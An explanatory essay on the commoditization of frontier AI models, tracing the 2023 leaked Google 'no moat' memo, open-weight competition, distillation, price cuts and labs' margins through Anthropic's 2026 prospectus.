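# Commoditization of frontier AI models and the erosion of labs' pricing power

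## The argument and the leaked Google memo of 2023

Critics of AI companies' high valuations argue that cheap and freely downloadable models will wipe out the profits of the companies that build the most capable ones. They reason that once a rival offers much the same ability for less, customers will switch, and the company that paid for the original advance will never earn its money back.

Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time, and the companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier labs. Most frontier models are closed, meaning customers can use them only through the maker or its licensed partners. Customers usually pay by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word or part of one. Open-weight models let anyone download, run and modify their trained parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Commoditization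 is the process by which rival products become interchangeable, so that buyers choose on price. It takes away a seller's pricing power, the ability to charge well above the cost of serving customers without losing them.

The price of a given level of ability can fall every year without reducing the labs' margins, as long as the labs keep releasing better models that customers will pay more for. In *The moat is moot*, Nicolas (2026) agrees with critics that prices are falling and disputes only their claim that the labs' profits must fall too. Much of the public argument treats the two claims as one.

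### How a lab earns money on a model

A lab first pays a large fixed cost, F, to develop and train a model. It pays F once, whether it then sells a great deal or nothing. Afterwards it sells use of the model at a price p per million tokens, and each million tokens costs it c to serve. Most of c goes on the computers that do the inference, which means running the trained model to answer requests. Over the whole period in which the model sells, with volume counted in millions of tokens:

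profit = (p − c) × volume − F

Competition pushes down the price, p. Suppose two labs sell models that customers regard as the same, and both charge $10 for something that costs $2 to serve. Either lab can take the other's customers by charging $9, and it still makes $7 on each sale. The other lab's best response is then to charge $8. Both labs have already spent the training cost, F, and can't recover any of it by refusing a sale, so they keep cutting prices. They stop somewhere near the serving cost, c, where each sale covers the cost of serving it but contributes nothing to F. An open-weight model can speed this up, because any company with suitable computers can sell access to it without having a training cost to recover.

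An invented example gives a sense of the sizes. Let F be $1 billion, p $10 and c $2, and let the lab sell 25 million units of a million tokens each month. The margin is $8 × 25 million, or $200 million a month, and the lab recovers F in five months. Now let an equal rival appear after four months and push p down to $3. The lab has recovered $800 million by then. The last $200 million comes in at $25 million a month and takes eight more months. Had the rival arrived after two months, $600 million would still have been outstanding, and the lab would have needed another two years. (The example holds sales constant. In practice a rival takes some customers away and a lower price brings in new ones.)

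So the lab's profit depends on the imitation lag, the time between a frontier model's release and the arrival of a cheaper model of similar capability. In the example, each extra month of lag is worth $175 million. Two years is also longer than a frontier model is usually worth buying at close to its launch price.

Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, compared GPT-5's earnings with OpenAI's development spending. They estimated that during GPT-5's four months as the flagship model, from August to December 2025, OpenAI took in about $6 billion and spent about $4 billion on inference, leaving $2 billion. It had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the release. They acknowledge that this is only a rough measure of GPT-5's development cost, because research can't be cleanly assigned to one model and some of the work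 will have gone into its successors. They compared frontier models to "rapidly-depreciating infrastructure" and noted that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5's base model within three months. Gemini 3 Pro was also a closed model, so a lab's selling period can be short even without competition from open-weight models.

Their estimate also shows why people disagree about whether labs make money, since a lab can earn a gross profit and still lose money after all its costs. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. OpenAI's was about 30% in the GPT-5 months. Operating margin is the share left after all operating costs, including research and training. OpenAI's spending on staff, marketing and administration used up roughly all of its gross margin, before any research. Epoch AI, the institute where Sevilla and colleagues work, has compiled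 similar figures for Anthropic in 2025 from press reports of the company's own projections. They put revenue at $4.5 billion and gross margin at 40%, but training spending at $4.1 billion and the loss at $5.2 billion, more than the company's entire revenue.

Gross margin is the better of the two measures for judging the commoditization argument, because cheap rivals push down p and gross margin is (p − c) divided by p. In the invented example, it drops from 80% to 33% when the rival arrives. An operating loss by itself is weak evidence, since a lab with plenty of pricing power will still report one if it spends heavily on a much larger next model.

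### The memo

The best-known statement of the argument came from inside Google. Luke Sernau, a senior software engineer, posted a document on an internal system in early April 2023, and colleagues shared it thousands of times over the next few weeks, according to *‘We have no secret sauce’* (Love, Metz and Alba, 2023), a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune. On 4 May, Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the text for the consulting firm SemiAnalysis in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. They got it from an anonymous person who had shared it on a public chat server, and said they had verified it. The document's timeline runs to 15 April, so if Bloomberg's date is right, somebody must have added to it after Sernau first posted it.

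"Moat" is Warren Buffett's term for a lasting advantage that keeps competitors from taking a company's profits. Daniel (2023), in *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett’s decades-old economic moat theory*, lists size that lowers costs, patents, a high cost of entry and a strong brand among the usual sources. For a frontier lab, the obvious candidate was the cost of entry, which Sernau claimed had collapsed in about a month.

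On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with between 7 and 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights only to researchers who applied for them. Somebody leaked the weights within a week. LLaMA could continue a text, but Meta had not trained it to follow instructions or hold a conversation. Academics and hobbyists began training it to do both.

They could afford to because of a technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A language model consists mostly of large tables of numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on new examples, adjusts every number in those tables. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a method that freezes the tables and adds a correction to them, which is the product of two thin tables, one tall and narrow, the other short and wide. Only the thin tables are trained. For a table of 4,096 rows by 4,096 columns, ordinary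 fine-tuning adjusts nearly 16.8 million numbers, while two thin tables of width 8 hold about 65,500. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the method cut the count of trained numbers by a factor of up to 10,000 and the graphics memory required to a third, with no loss of quality on the paper's tests.

Developers quickly built on LLaMA. On 13 March a Stanford group released Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that followed instructions, and a developer reproduced the training with LoRA in hours on a single consumer graphics card. Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter model from a group of universities, came out on 19 March and cost $300 to train. Koala, from Berkeley, cost $100 to train. *Leaked Google document* (Willison, 2023) describes a chart Sernau included of the scores that OpenAI's GPT-4 gave to several models' answers. With ChatGPT at 100%, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 68%, Alpaca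 76% and Vicuna 92%, one point below Google's own chatbot, Bard. Sernau called the scoring method suspect but thought the improvement was real. In tests by Koala's developers, human judges preferred Koala to ChatGPT or saw no difference more than half the time.

Sernau concluded from these few weeks that LoRA corrections stack. One contributor improves how a model follows instructions, and others add dialogue, reasoning or tool use, without anyone paying for another full training run. A lab that trains a giant model from scratch discards all such improvements each time. Because a correction cost about $100 and took less than a day, he expected small models to make up for their size before long, and he wrote that the best were "already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT". He therefore thought Google's giant models were slowing the company down.

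Sernau concluded that people would not pay for a restricted model when a free, unrestricted one was about as good. In terms of the formula, an imitator's F had dropped to a few hundred dollars, the imitation lag to weeks and the imitator's price to zero. He thought secrecy would not help either, because Google's researchers kept leaving for competitors and took what they knew with them. He saw Meta as the one clear winner, because outsiders were improving its architecture for free and it could put the improvements straight into its products. He advised Google to try for the same position by publishing the weights of some of its smaller models and accepting less control over them.

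### Objections at the time

Patel and Ahmad prefaced the memo with a note saying that they and the other researchers they had asked disagreed with it. SemiAnalysis gave some of its reasons that August in *Google Gemini Eats The World* (Patel and Nishball, 2023), which described open-source developers as "GPU-poor", meaning short of the chips needed for training. Patel and Nishball wrote that these developers were tuning small models on the outputs of larger ones, chasing leaderboards that rewarded style over accuracy, and depending on what Meta chose to give them. They saw no way for these developers to compete without, among other things, more than 10 trillion tokens of clean training data.

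Other critics focused on business advantages. Interconnects argued in *Unfortunately, OpenAI and Google have moats* that the companies' advantage was their users. Daily chatbot users supply a company with the varied, realistic requests that good fine-tuning needs and that are hard to scrape from the web. They also form habits, and the newsletter's rule of thumb was that an ordinary user will switch only to a product that is about ten times better. It added that most of the open models Sernau admired had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs, so their makers had depended on OpenAI. Stanford's Hazy Research (2023) agreed with Sernau that the technical moats were eroding but thought that the business and resource moats "aren't going anywhere".

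Roth reported in *That Google memo about having ‘no moat’ in AI was real* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told The Verge in July that he believed the memo was real but disagreed with its conclusions. He had not read it in detail. He based his case on Google and DeepMind's record of producing breakthroughs and did not address Sernau's reasoning about fine-tuning.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested that reasoning within weeks in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. One of them, Xinyang Geng, was the first author of Koala, a model Sernau had cited as evidence. The team fine-tuned models with between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, drawn largely from ChatGPT's answers, and had about 70 paid raters compare the results with ChatGPT's in a blind test. The raters judged about 70% of the imitation models' answers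 at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on standard tests of knowledge, factual recall and programming, the imitation models did no better than the LLaMA they had started from, and sometimes worse, however much imitation data they were trained on. Starting from a larger base model did raise the scores steadily. The imitation models had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and raters without expertise missed the errors.

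This is strong evidence against the memo's central technical step, because it explains why the demonstrations of March and April looked so good. But the paper's finding is narrower than its title suggests. When Gudibande and colleagues trained a model on some 6,000 examples of a single task, answering factual questions of the kind people look up on Wikipedia, it quickly approached ChatGPT's accuracy on that task, so copying a narrow skill was already cheap in 2023. They also left open whether a far larger and more varied set of copied answers could close the gap in general ability.

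### What became of the predictions

Strong open models arrived sooner than many of Sernau's critics would have guessed, but they came from well-funded companies that trained large models from scratch, which he had called the hard path. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a survey, lists Meta's Llama 2 in July 2023 and Mixtral from the French company Mistral that December, followed by Llama 3, with up to 405 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion, from the Chinese lab that later made the R1 reasoning model. Sernau had urged Google to think about models below 20 billion parameters. Community fine-tunes also multiplied, but mostly on top of the Llama models, so the improvements that stacked corrections were supposed to provide came instead from each new base model Meta paid for.

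The pattern has held since. *K2-Horizon* (November 2026) presents a family of six fully open models, four of them pre-trained on 22 trillion tokens each. The largest, with 375 billion parameters, comes first or second on most tests of coding and agentic work against four open-weight models of about the same date. The project also supports a smaller prediction of Sernau's, that carefully made data would matter more than quantity. Its training mix includes about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, and the developers chose the mix by the test scores they expected from it. Data curation has become standard practice, but at a scale hobbyists cannot afford.

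*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) restates Sernau's thesis in academic form and dates serious open competition from LLaMA, which it treats as a deliberate commitment by Meta to public weights. In fact, Meta had restricted the weights, and they became public through a leak. The paper is more accurate about later events, including OpenAI's eventual release of its own open-weight models, gpt-oss. In that case, Sernau's advice has held up better than his forecast, because a lab can give away a lesser model and still keep its best one closed.

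His forecast of who would win needs the most revision. For about two years Meta did much as he had recommended to Google, releasing the weights of successive Llama generations. In the summer of 2025 it began what it calls a ground-up overhaul of its AI work. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), published on 12 October 2026, announced the company's most capable models to date, which it offers only through its own programming interface, coding tool and apps. Three days later Meta published the weights of a different model, with 816 billion parameters (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). The licence carries "limited commercial terms" and lets many developers, though evidently not all, use the model free.

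If owning the open ecosystem were worth as much as Sernau supposed, Meta would have had good reason to publish Muse Wonder too. Patience (2026) writes in *Edition 15* of his industry newsletter that Meta earns nothing directly from either Muse Wonder, which is closed, or Muse Spark Open. That is slightly overstated, because Meta reserves the fullest version of Muse Wonder for subscribers to its coding tool. But he points out that Meta has no cloud business or corporate sales force to sell the closed model, and he expects Muse Spark Open to be good enough for many of the buyers that Muse Wonder needs.

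## How cheap and open models push prices down

Meta's free model is one of several pressures on what a frontier lab can charge. Some lower the serving cost c, which on its own helps a lab. Others lower the price p, reduce the lab's volume, or lead to an equally good, cheaper model arriving sooner.

### Cheaper inference

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year, the same range as in *The Price of Progress* (2025). Epoch gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to get 27% of them right. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, but the total cost was about a third as much, equivalent to a roughly fivefold fall per year.

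Developers train small models on the worked answers of large ones, so a small model soon matches an older, larger one. Newer models also reach an answer in fewer steps, serving software wastes less chip time, and new chips do more calculations per dollar. AI models now make some of these efficiency improvements themselves. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote some of the low-level code that runs on the chips, which helped cut the cost of serving the model by 20%.

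Epoch AI earlier published much larger estimates. It found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test, and 40-fold a year for GPT-4's performance on a set of PhD-level science questions. Epoch has since called that analysis less than ideal because it left out reasoning models and developers may have trained for the tests. The newer estimate partly shares the second weakness, since small models trained on the answers of large ones do better on benchmarks than on other tasks.

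A lower serving cost, c, widens a lab's margin if nothing else changes. In the previous section's invented example, halving c from $2 to $1 would raise the gross margin from 80% to 90%. The lab loses this benefit only when rivals have the same savings and pass them on to customers.

### How rivals catch up

A lab that wants to match a frontier model can skip much of the original work by reading published methods and hiring people who have done the job before, as Sernau complained Google's competitors were doing. Both help it avoid failed experiments, which lowers its F and shortens the imitation lag.

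Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can save still more. The copier buys access to the stronger model, sends it many problems, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to reproduce them. The original lab had to pay for long trial and error to get a model that could produce those answers. In 2023 Gudibande and colleagues found that this kind of copying transferred ChatGPT's style but little of its ability. Epoch now cites distillation from a frontier model's reasoning as a leading example of how small models catch up with large ones.

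In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much capability the labs gained, and Anthropic benefits commercially if people believe its rivals copy it. According to Finout, which sells cost-management software, Anthropic also screens requests to its Claude Fable 5 model for signs of distillation and has a weaker model answer the suspicious ones.

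Using an index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch had estimated the lag at around three months. The index is too coarse to rank models precisely. Its uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in April, is 11 points wide.

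Other tests show longer lags. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail by four to six months on public benchmarks but by eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see or train for. On cybersecurity tasks, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in October 2026. The UK's AI Safety Institute found a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). A company's own work is more like a private test than a public one, so four months probably understates the lag for many buyers.

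In the invented example, a four-month lead left the lab $200 million short of its training cost, but an eight-month lead would leave it $600 million ahead. These estimates of the lead cover only open-weight rivals, though, and a closed rival may arrive sooner, as Gemini 3 Pro did.

### Many sellers of the same model

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its control over the price. Companies such as Together and Fireworks run other developers' open-weight models and sell access by the token. Companies hosting the same model can compete only on price, speed and reliability, so the price drifts towards what the most efficient hosts spend on serving it.

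A closed lab can still charge more than the hosts, but only by as much as its better model is worth to the customer. Suppose hosts sell an open model at $1 per million tokens, and the closed model makes fewer mistakes, which saves a software company $6 on the same work. The lab can then charge up to $7. If a new open model at the same price closes enough of the quality gap to halve that saving, the lab can charge at most $4, even though its own costs have not changed.

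Price data give some support to this account. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* tracks the lowest price of a model that reaches a given score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Prices of openly licensed models fell more slowly, and more evenly across quality levels, than prices of all models together. One would expect this if open models already sold near cost while makers of closed models still had room to cut their margins. The trend changes around May 2024, and the paper suggests that cheap open models may have pulled down the prices of later closed ones.

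### Sending easy work to cheaper models

Routing, or sending each task to the cheapest model that can do it, reduces how much a frontier lab sells without necessarily lowering its price. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes an experiment in which the coding-software company Cursor measured how much routing can save. Cursor had teams of AI agents rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, without the source code or internet access. Planner agents divided up the job and worker agents wrote the code. Cursor then checked the result against millions of database queries with known answers, a test the agents did not know about.

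The job cost $10,565 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as both planner and worker, including $9,373 for the workers. It cost $1,339 with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 as the planner and Cursor's own small model, Composer 2.5, as the worker, including $411 for the workers. Spending on frontier labs' models therefore fell from $10,565 to about $930, and both versions eventually passed every test.

Switching to one cheaper model, without dividing up the work, would have achieved more than nine-tenths of that saving, since The Decoder reports that a run with Grok 4.5 in both roles cost $1,928. The experiment covered a single task with an unusually complete specification, and Cursor sells the model that did the lower-cost work. In everyday use, someone has to judge in advance which tasks are easy. Pike, in *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents*, compares this to picking jobs for a junior developer, where most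 are as easy as they look but an occasional one is harder.

Token prices can also mislead anyone routing tasks between models. Cursor also tried Anthropic's Fable 5 as the planner. It cost about twice as much per token as Opus 4.8 but used so few tokens that planning cost slightly less. The workers it directed, however, used several times as many tokens as those under Opus 4.8, and the whole run cost more.

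### DeepSeek R1 and the fall in Nvidia's shares

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, along with the model's weights and an account of how it was trained. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this approach with o1 the previous September. R1 scored about as well as o1 on mathematics and programming, but DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, about 96% less than the $15 and $60 OpenAI charged for o1.

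Some of the gap came from cheaper serving, because DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) attributes the rest to OpenAI's market power, arguing that nobody could have sold reasoning profitably at $0.55 if it were inherently expensive. That is plausible but unproven, because o1 may have cost more to run and DeepSeek may have been selling at a loss.

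Public attention settled on a different number, the $5.6 million that DeepSeek gave in V3's technical report as the cost of the final training run. DeepSeek calculated it from about 2.8 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and warned that it left out earlier research and experiments. It also left out salaries, the purchase of the chips and the further training that turned V3 into R1. A lab's F includes all of these, so the $5.6 million shows that one training run had become cheap, but it is a much poorer guide to what it costs to become a lab that can do one.

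Nvidia makes most of the chips on which labs train and run their models. On 27 January its shares fell 17% and it lost about $589 billion of market value, at that time the largest one-day loss by any company on the US stock market. Investors feared that if DeepSeek could do so much with so little computing, everybody would need fewer chips. The shares recovered within months, and in July Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion.

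Nvidia's share price is poor evidence about the frontier labs' margins, although many people took the sell-off as a judgment on the labs. Nvidia supplies the labs, and its chips are one of their largest costs. A way to serve customers with fewer chips could therefore hurt Nvidia and help the labs. Lower model prices can also hurt the labs while helping Nvidia. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* quotes the investor Gavin Baker, who argues that thin margins at the labs are good for chipmakers, cloud companies and software firms because cheaper models mean more use.

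Baker's argument that total demand for chips rises if lower prices lead people to use AI much more was also the main reply to the panic of January 2025. Chip sales since then have been consistent with it. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That figure doesn't show how much of the growth cheap models caused, because labs also bought chips for training.

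R1's effect on OpenAI's own prices was slower and less dramatic. OpenAI still charged $10 per million input tokens for its next large reasoning model, o3, at its release in April 2025, then cut the price to $2 in June. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They contrast it with two open-weight models of 2026, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, which they consider capable of many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's fortune.

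### The price cuts of 2026

In mid-July 2026, Meta, SpaceX and Moonshot released competitive models within eight days. Big Technology reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 rivalled Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on some benchmarks at a fraction of the price, and SpaceX's Grok 4.5 rivalled it in coding at less than half the price. Only Moonshot's Kimi K3 was expected to have open weights, which means that much of the pressure on prices came from closed models.

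On 30 July OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its smallest current model, by 80%, from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens and from $6 to $1.20 per million output tokens. It cut the price of the mid-sized Terra by 20% and did not change the price of Sol, its flagship. Three weeks later it temporarily cut Sol's price from $5 to $4 for input and from $30 to $20 for output as a promotion, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on its developer forum. OpenAI said it was passing on efficiency gains, and claimed that Luna matched the frontier models of a year earlier at about 6% of their cost per task.

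OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% three weeks after launch. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that such cuts often come months after a launch, and mentions pressure from cheap Chinese models. The gains OpenAI quantified, 20% lower serving costs and 15% more efficient token generation, are far too small to explain the cut by themselves. Either OpenAI had made other large savings or Luna's launch price was well above its cost.

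What businesses actually pay has also fallen. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports data from Ramp, a platform companies use to manage spending. The average price US businesses paid per million tokens fell 41%, from a peak of $1.15 in March to $0.68 in September. OpenAI's average price dropped to $0.48 and Anthropic's to $0.90. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, attributes the overall decline partly to price cuts and partly to customers moving to cheaper models, so the 41% figure overstates how much any given model's price fell.

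List prices at the start of December 2026 vary widely. The figures below come from OpenAI's price lists, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and *Pricing*, and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*, except the figure for Kimi K3, which is its launch price.

| Model | Maker | Input, $ per million tokens | Output, $ per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 8.00 | 40.00 |
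| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 8.00 | 40.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.00 | 20.00 |
| Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon | Google | 4.00 | 20.00 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 3.00 | 15.00 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | Moonshot | 3.00 | 15.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | OpenAI | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 0.10 | 0.50 |

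### Prices that have not fallen

Prices for the most capable models have not fallen in the same way. In April 2026 OpenAI's best generally available model, GPT-5.5, cost $5 for input and $30 for output. GPT-6 Astra launched at $10 and $50, and GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 and $40. Anthropic cut its Opus price from $15 and $75 for Opus 4.1 in 2025 to $5 and $25 for Opus 4.8, but then introduced Fable 5 above the Opus line at $10 and $50. Google sold its two largest Gemini 4 models at half price until 30 November and at full price from the next day. Buyers who always want the best model therefore pay more per token than they did in the spring, while those content with last year's ability pay far less.

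Du's paper tries to measure this split. It sorts 62 prices from 2020 to 2026 into tiers by the cost of a million input tokens: economy models below $0.50, mid-tier models up to $5, and flagships above that. It then fits each tier with a curve that falls by a constant percentage each year. The price of economy models halves every 1.10 years and that of mid-tier models every 1.55 years. For flagships the estimated halving time is 3.59 years, but the curve explains only 3% of the variation in prices, so there is no clear trend.

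These rates are much slower than Epoch's five- to tenfold a year because Epoch tracks the price of a fixed level of ability. The models in each of Du's tiers keep getting better, so buyers get part of the gain as higher quality instead of lower prices.

The flagship result needs some caution because Du sorts models by price. A flagship whose price drops below $5 leaves the tier, so the tier can't show the full decline. The paper also applies its tiers inconsistently, tracing the mid-tier from GPT-4 at $30 even though it classes that model as a flagship elsewhere. Even in the lower tiers, the curves explain only 19% and 31% of the variation. The 2026 list prices support Du's conclusion better than the regression does.

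Flagship models may be expensive partly because of how labs now improve them. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that much recent progress comes from models working longer on each problem, which raises the cost of every use. Epoch replies that the cost of any given ability soon falls. Both can be right, in which case the newest abilities will stay expensive while older ones keep getting cheaper.

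Open weights do not guarantee a low price either. Some Chinese labs raised prices in 2026, including Z.ai, which raised the price of its coding subscription when it launched GLM-5 in February. Kimi K3's launch price of $3 and $15 is 50% more than Anthropic now charges for Sonnet 5.5. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and competition between hosts can't push its price below the cost of running a model that large. In July the investor Tunguz calculated that the median open-weight frontier model was only about 15% cheaper than GPT-5.2, although the cheapest, DeepSeek's V4 Flash, was roughly 90% cheaper.

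## What has happened to the labs' sales and margins

If the frontier labs were losing business to cheap models, many buyers would be switching and the labs' gross margins would be shrinking. Since 2025, researchers have used marketplace data to study whether buyers are switching. Estimates of the labs' margins were mostly guesswork until Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026.

### Who buys the cheap models

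*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) used data from Microsoft's cloud service Azure and from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can access hundreds of models through one connection. It found that open-weight models cost nearly 90% less than closed models with the same benchmark score. Even so, open-weight models accounted for only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in both January and December 2025. Their share reached 45% in August, although the paper's introduction says it stayed below 30%. It fell back once developers took up Grok Code Fast 1, a closed coding model from xAI.

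Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, also used OpenRouter data and put closed models at about 80% of use and 96% of revenue, which implies that the average closed token earned about six times as much as the average open one. They estimated that buyers could have saved $24.8 billion by switching to open models that were cheaper and scored at least as well on benchmarks. To get that figure, they extrapolated from one marketplace to the whole industry and assumed that benchmark scores measure quality accurately. Since open models trail by more on private tests than on public ones, some of that money probably bought quality that the benchmarks missed.

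Open models' share of tokens on OpenRouter rose again in 2026, but this is a poor guide to the labs' income. OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers, many of them at startups. In late 2025, they used nearly half of their tokens for programming and about 15% for role-play. A bank that buys directly from Anthropic doesn't appear in the data. Token shares also exaggerate the labs' loss of revenue. If open models doubled their share of tokens from 20% to 40% and closed models still cost six times as much per token, closed models would still account for 90% of spending.

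### What a price cut does to revenue

A price cut raises a lab's revenue if the price elasticity of demand (the percentage rise in use that follows a 1% fall in price) is above one. Two studies of OpenRouter produced very different estimates of this elasticity.

Demirer and colleagues compared companies hosting the same open-weight model on the same day. A host that charged 1% less sold about 1.1% more tokens. Some of this response came from OpenRouter's software, which can choose a host automatically and takes price into account. OpenRouter's study of its traffic, by Aubakirova and Midha (2025), compared different models. A model that was 1% cheaper had only 0.05% to 0.07% more use.

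The second estimate is a correlation, and it understates how much price matters because better models both cost more and attract more use. Regressions by Demirer and colleagues give an idea of the size of this bias, as their estimate rose from 0.55 to 1.08 when they accounted for which model the customer was buying.

The first estimate has the opposite limitation as a guide to frontier labs. Customers can get the same model from different hosts, so a host that cuts its price takes sales from the others. If all hosts cut prices together, none would gain customers this way. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect the elasticity of the whole market to be substantially lower than 1.1, at least in the short run. They say the response could be larger over several years, because companies need time to find uses for AI.

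Suppose a seller charges $10 for something that costs $2 to serve, and cuts the price by 20%. With an elasticity of 1.1, it sells 28% more and its revenue rises by 2%, but its gross profit falls by 4% because serving the extra use costs more than the added revenue. With an elasticity of 0.06, revenue falls by 19% and gross profit by 24%. So even at the higher estimate, a lab has little reason to start a price war, though it may have to match rivals' price cuts.

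The labs' sales have grown mostly because customers found new uses and moved to better models. On OpenRouter, the move to better models helped keep the average price of input tokens close to $1 per million throughout 2025. The average price on Ramp's platform fell 41% in 2026, which suggests that the move to better models was no longer enough to keep the average up.

### Why customers stay

Routing work between models was rare among ordinary companies in mid-2025. In the Azure data, just over half of firms used a single model in a given month. Most of those that used several gave one model over 90% of their work, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as a sign that firms were trying out the others. Azure mainly sold OpenAI's models at the time, so the data can't show how many firms also had an account with Anthropic or Google.

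The paper suggests several reasons buyers pass up a cheaper model with the same score. The scores may miss differences that matter in real work, and buyers may worry about privacy, an unfamiliar brand or poor customer support. Changing supplier also takes work, because a company has to connect its software to another service, rewrite instructions tuned for the old model and test the results again. Marketplaces such as OpenRouter remove the need for a new connection, but the company still has to do the rewriting and testing.

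Customers can stay loyal to a lab while dropping its old model as soon as a new one comes out. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the OpenRouter marketplace fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose. Use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. This loyalty looks weaker over a longer period. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the marketplace at some point in 2025, and the ten models that held about 60% of its tokens in December had all been released after February.

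Most work doesn't need the best model. In December 2025, 90% of OpenRouter's tokens went to models scoring about 0.6 or less on a combined benchmark index, while the best available model scored above 0.7. On average, programmers used the most capable models and translators used the least capable ones. The labs' high prices therefore depend heavily on a few demanding kinds of work, above all coding.

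### Two different criticisms

Ed Zitron, who writes the newsletter *Where's Your Ed At*, is probably the best-known critic of the labs' finances. In October 2025 he reported that Anthropic had spent $2.66 billion on Amazon's cloud in the first nine months of the year, against revenue he estimated at no more than $2.55 billion. In November he reported that OpenAI had spent about $8.7 billion on inference over the same nine months, roughly twice the revenue implied by its payments to Microsoft. He concluded that the labs were selling their products for less than they cost to provide. He also regards the models as largely interchangeable.

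The criticism that labs sell below cost is separate from the commoditization argument, and the two call for different evidence. A lab that sells below cost has no margin for rivals to take away, and its prices would be too low even if it had no competitors. The commoditization argument concerns a lab that earns a margin and then loses it. If both criticisms were right, competition would stop the labs from raising prices enough to cover their costs.

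The technology analyst Benedict Evans relies on the second criticism. He argues that several labs have models of similar quality and that none has a network effect, in which a product becomes more useful as more people use it. The models could then become infrastructure sold at close to cost, with the profits going to companies that build products on top. This could happen even if every lab is profitable today.

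SemiAnalysis, which published the Google memo, takes the opposite view of Anthropic. Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, argued in July that the company had won the business market with its coding tool, Claude Code, and was making money from it. They expected it to spend its margins on better models, which would extend its lead over closed and open competitors and let it keep charging a premium. They thought Anthropic could become the first company worth $6 trillion.

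### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic had to disclose its finances before selling shares to the public. It filed its prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), on 26 October and added third-quarter results a week later.

The filings put Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2025 at about $2.54 billion, almost exactly Zitron's estimate. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that in the last quarter of 2025 the company took in less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent buying or renting computing capacity. That alone doesn't prove that it sold below cost, because labs also use this capacity to train models.

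Six months later, in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute. Even if it had used all of that compute to serve customers, it would have had 52% of its revenue left. After research, staff and other operating costs, it made an operating profit of $974 million. Anthropic may still lose money on some heavy subscription users, but it was no longer selling its products as a whole for less than they cost.

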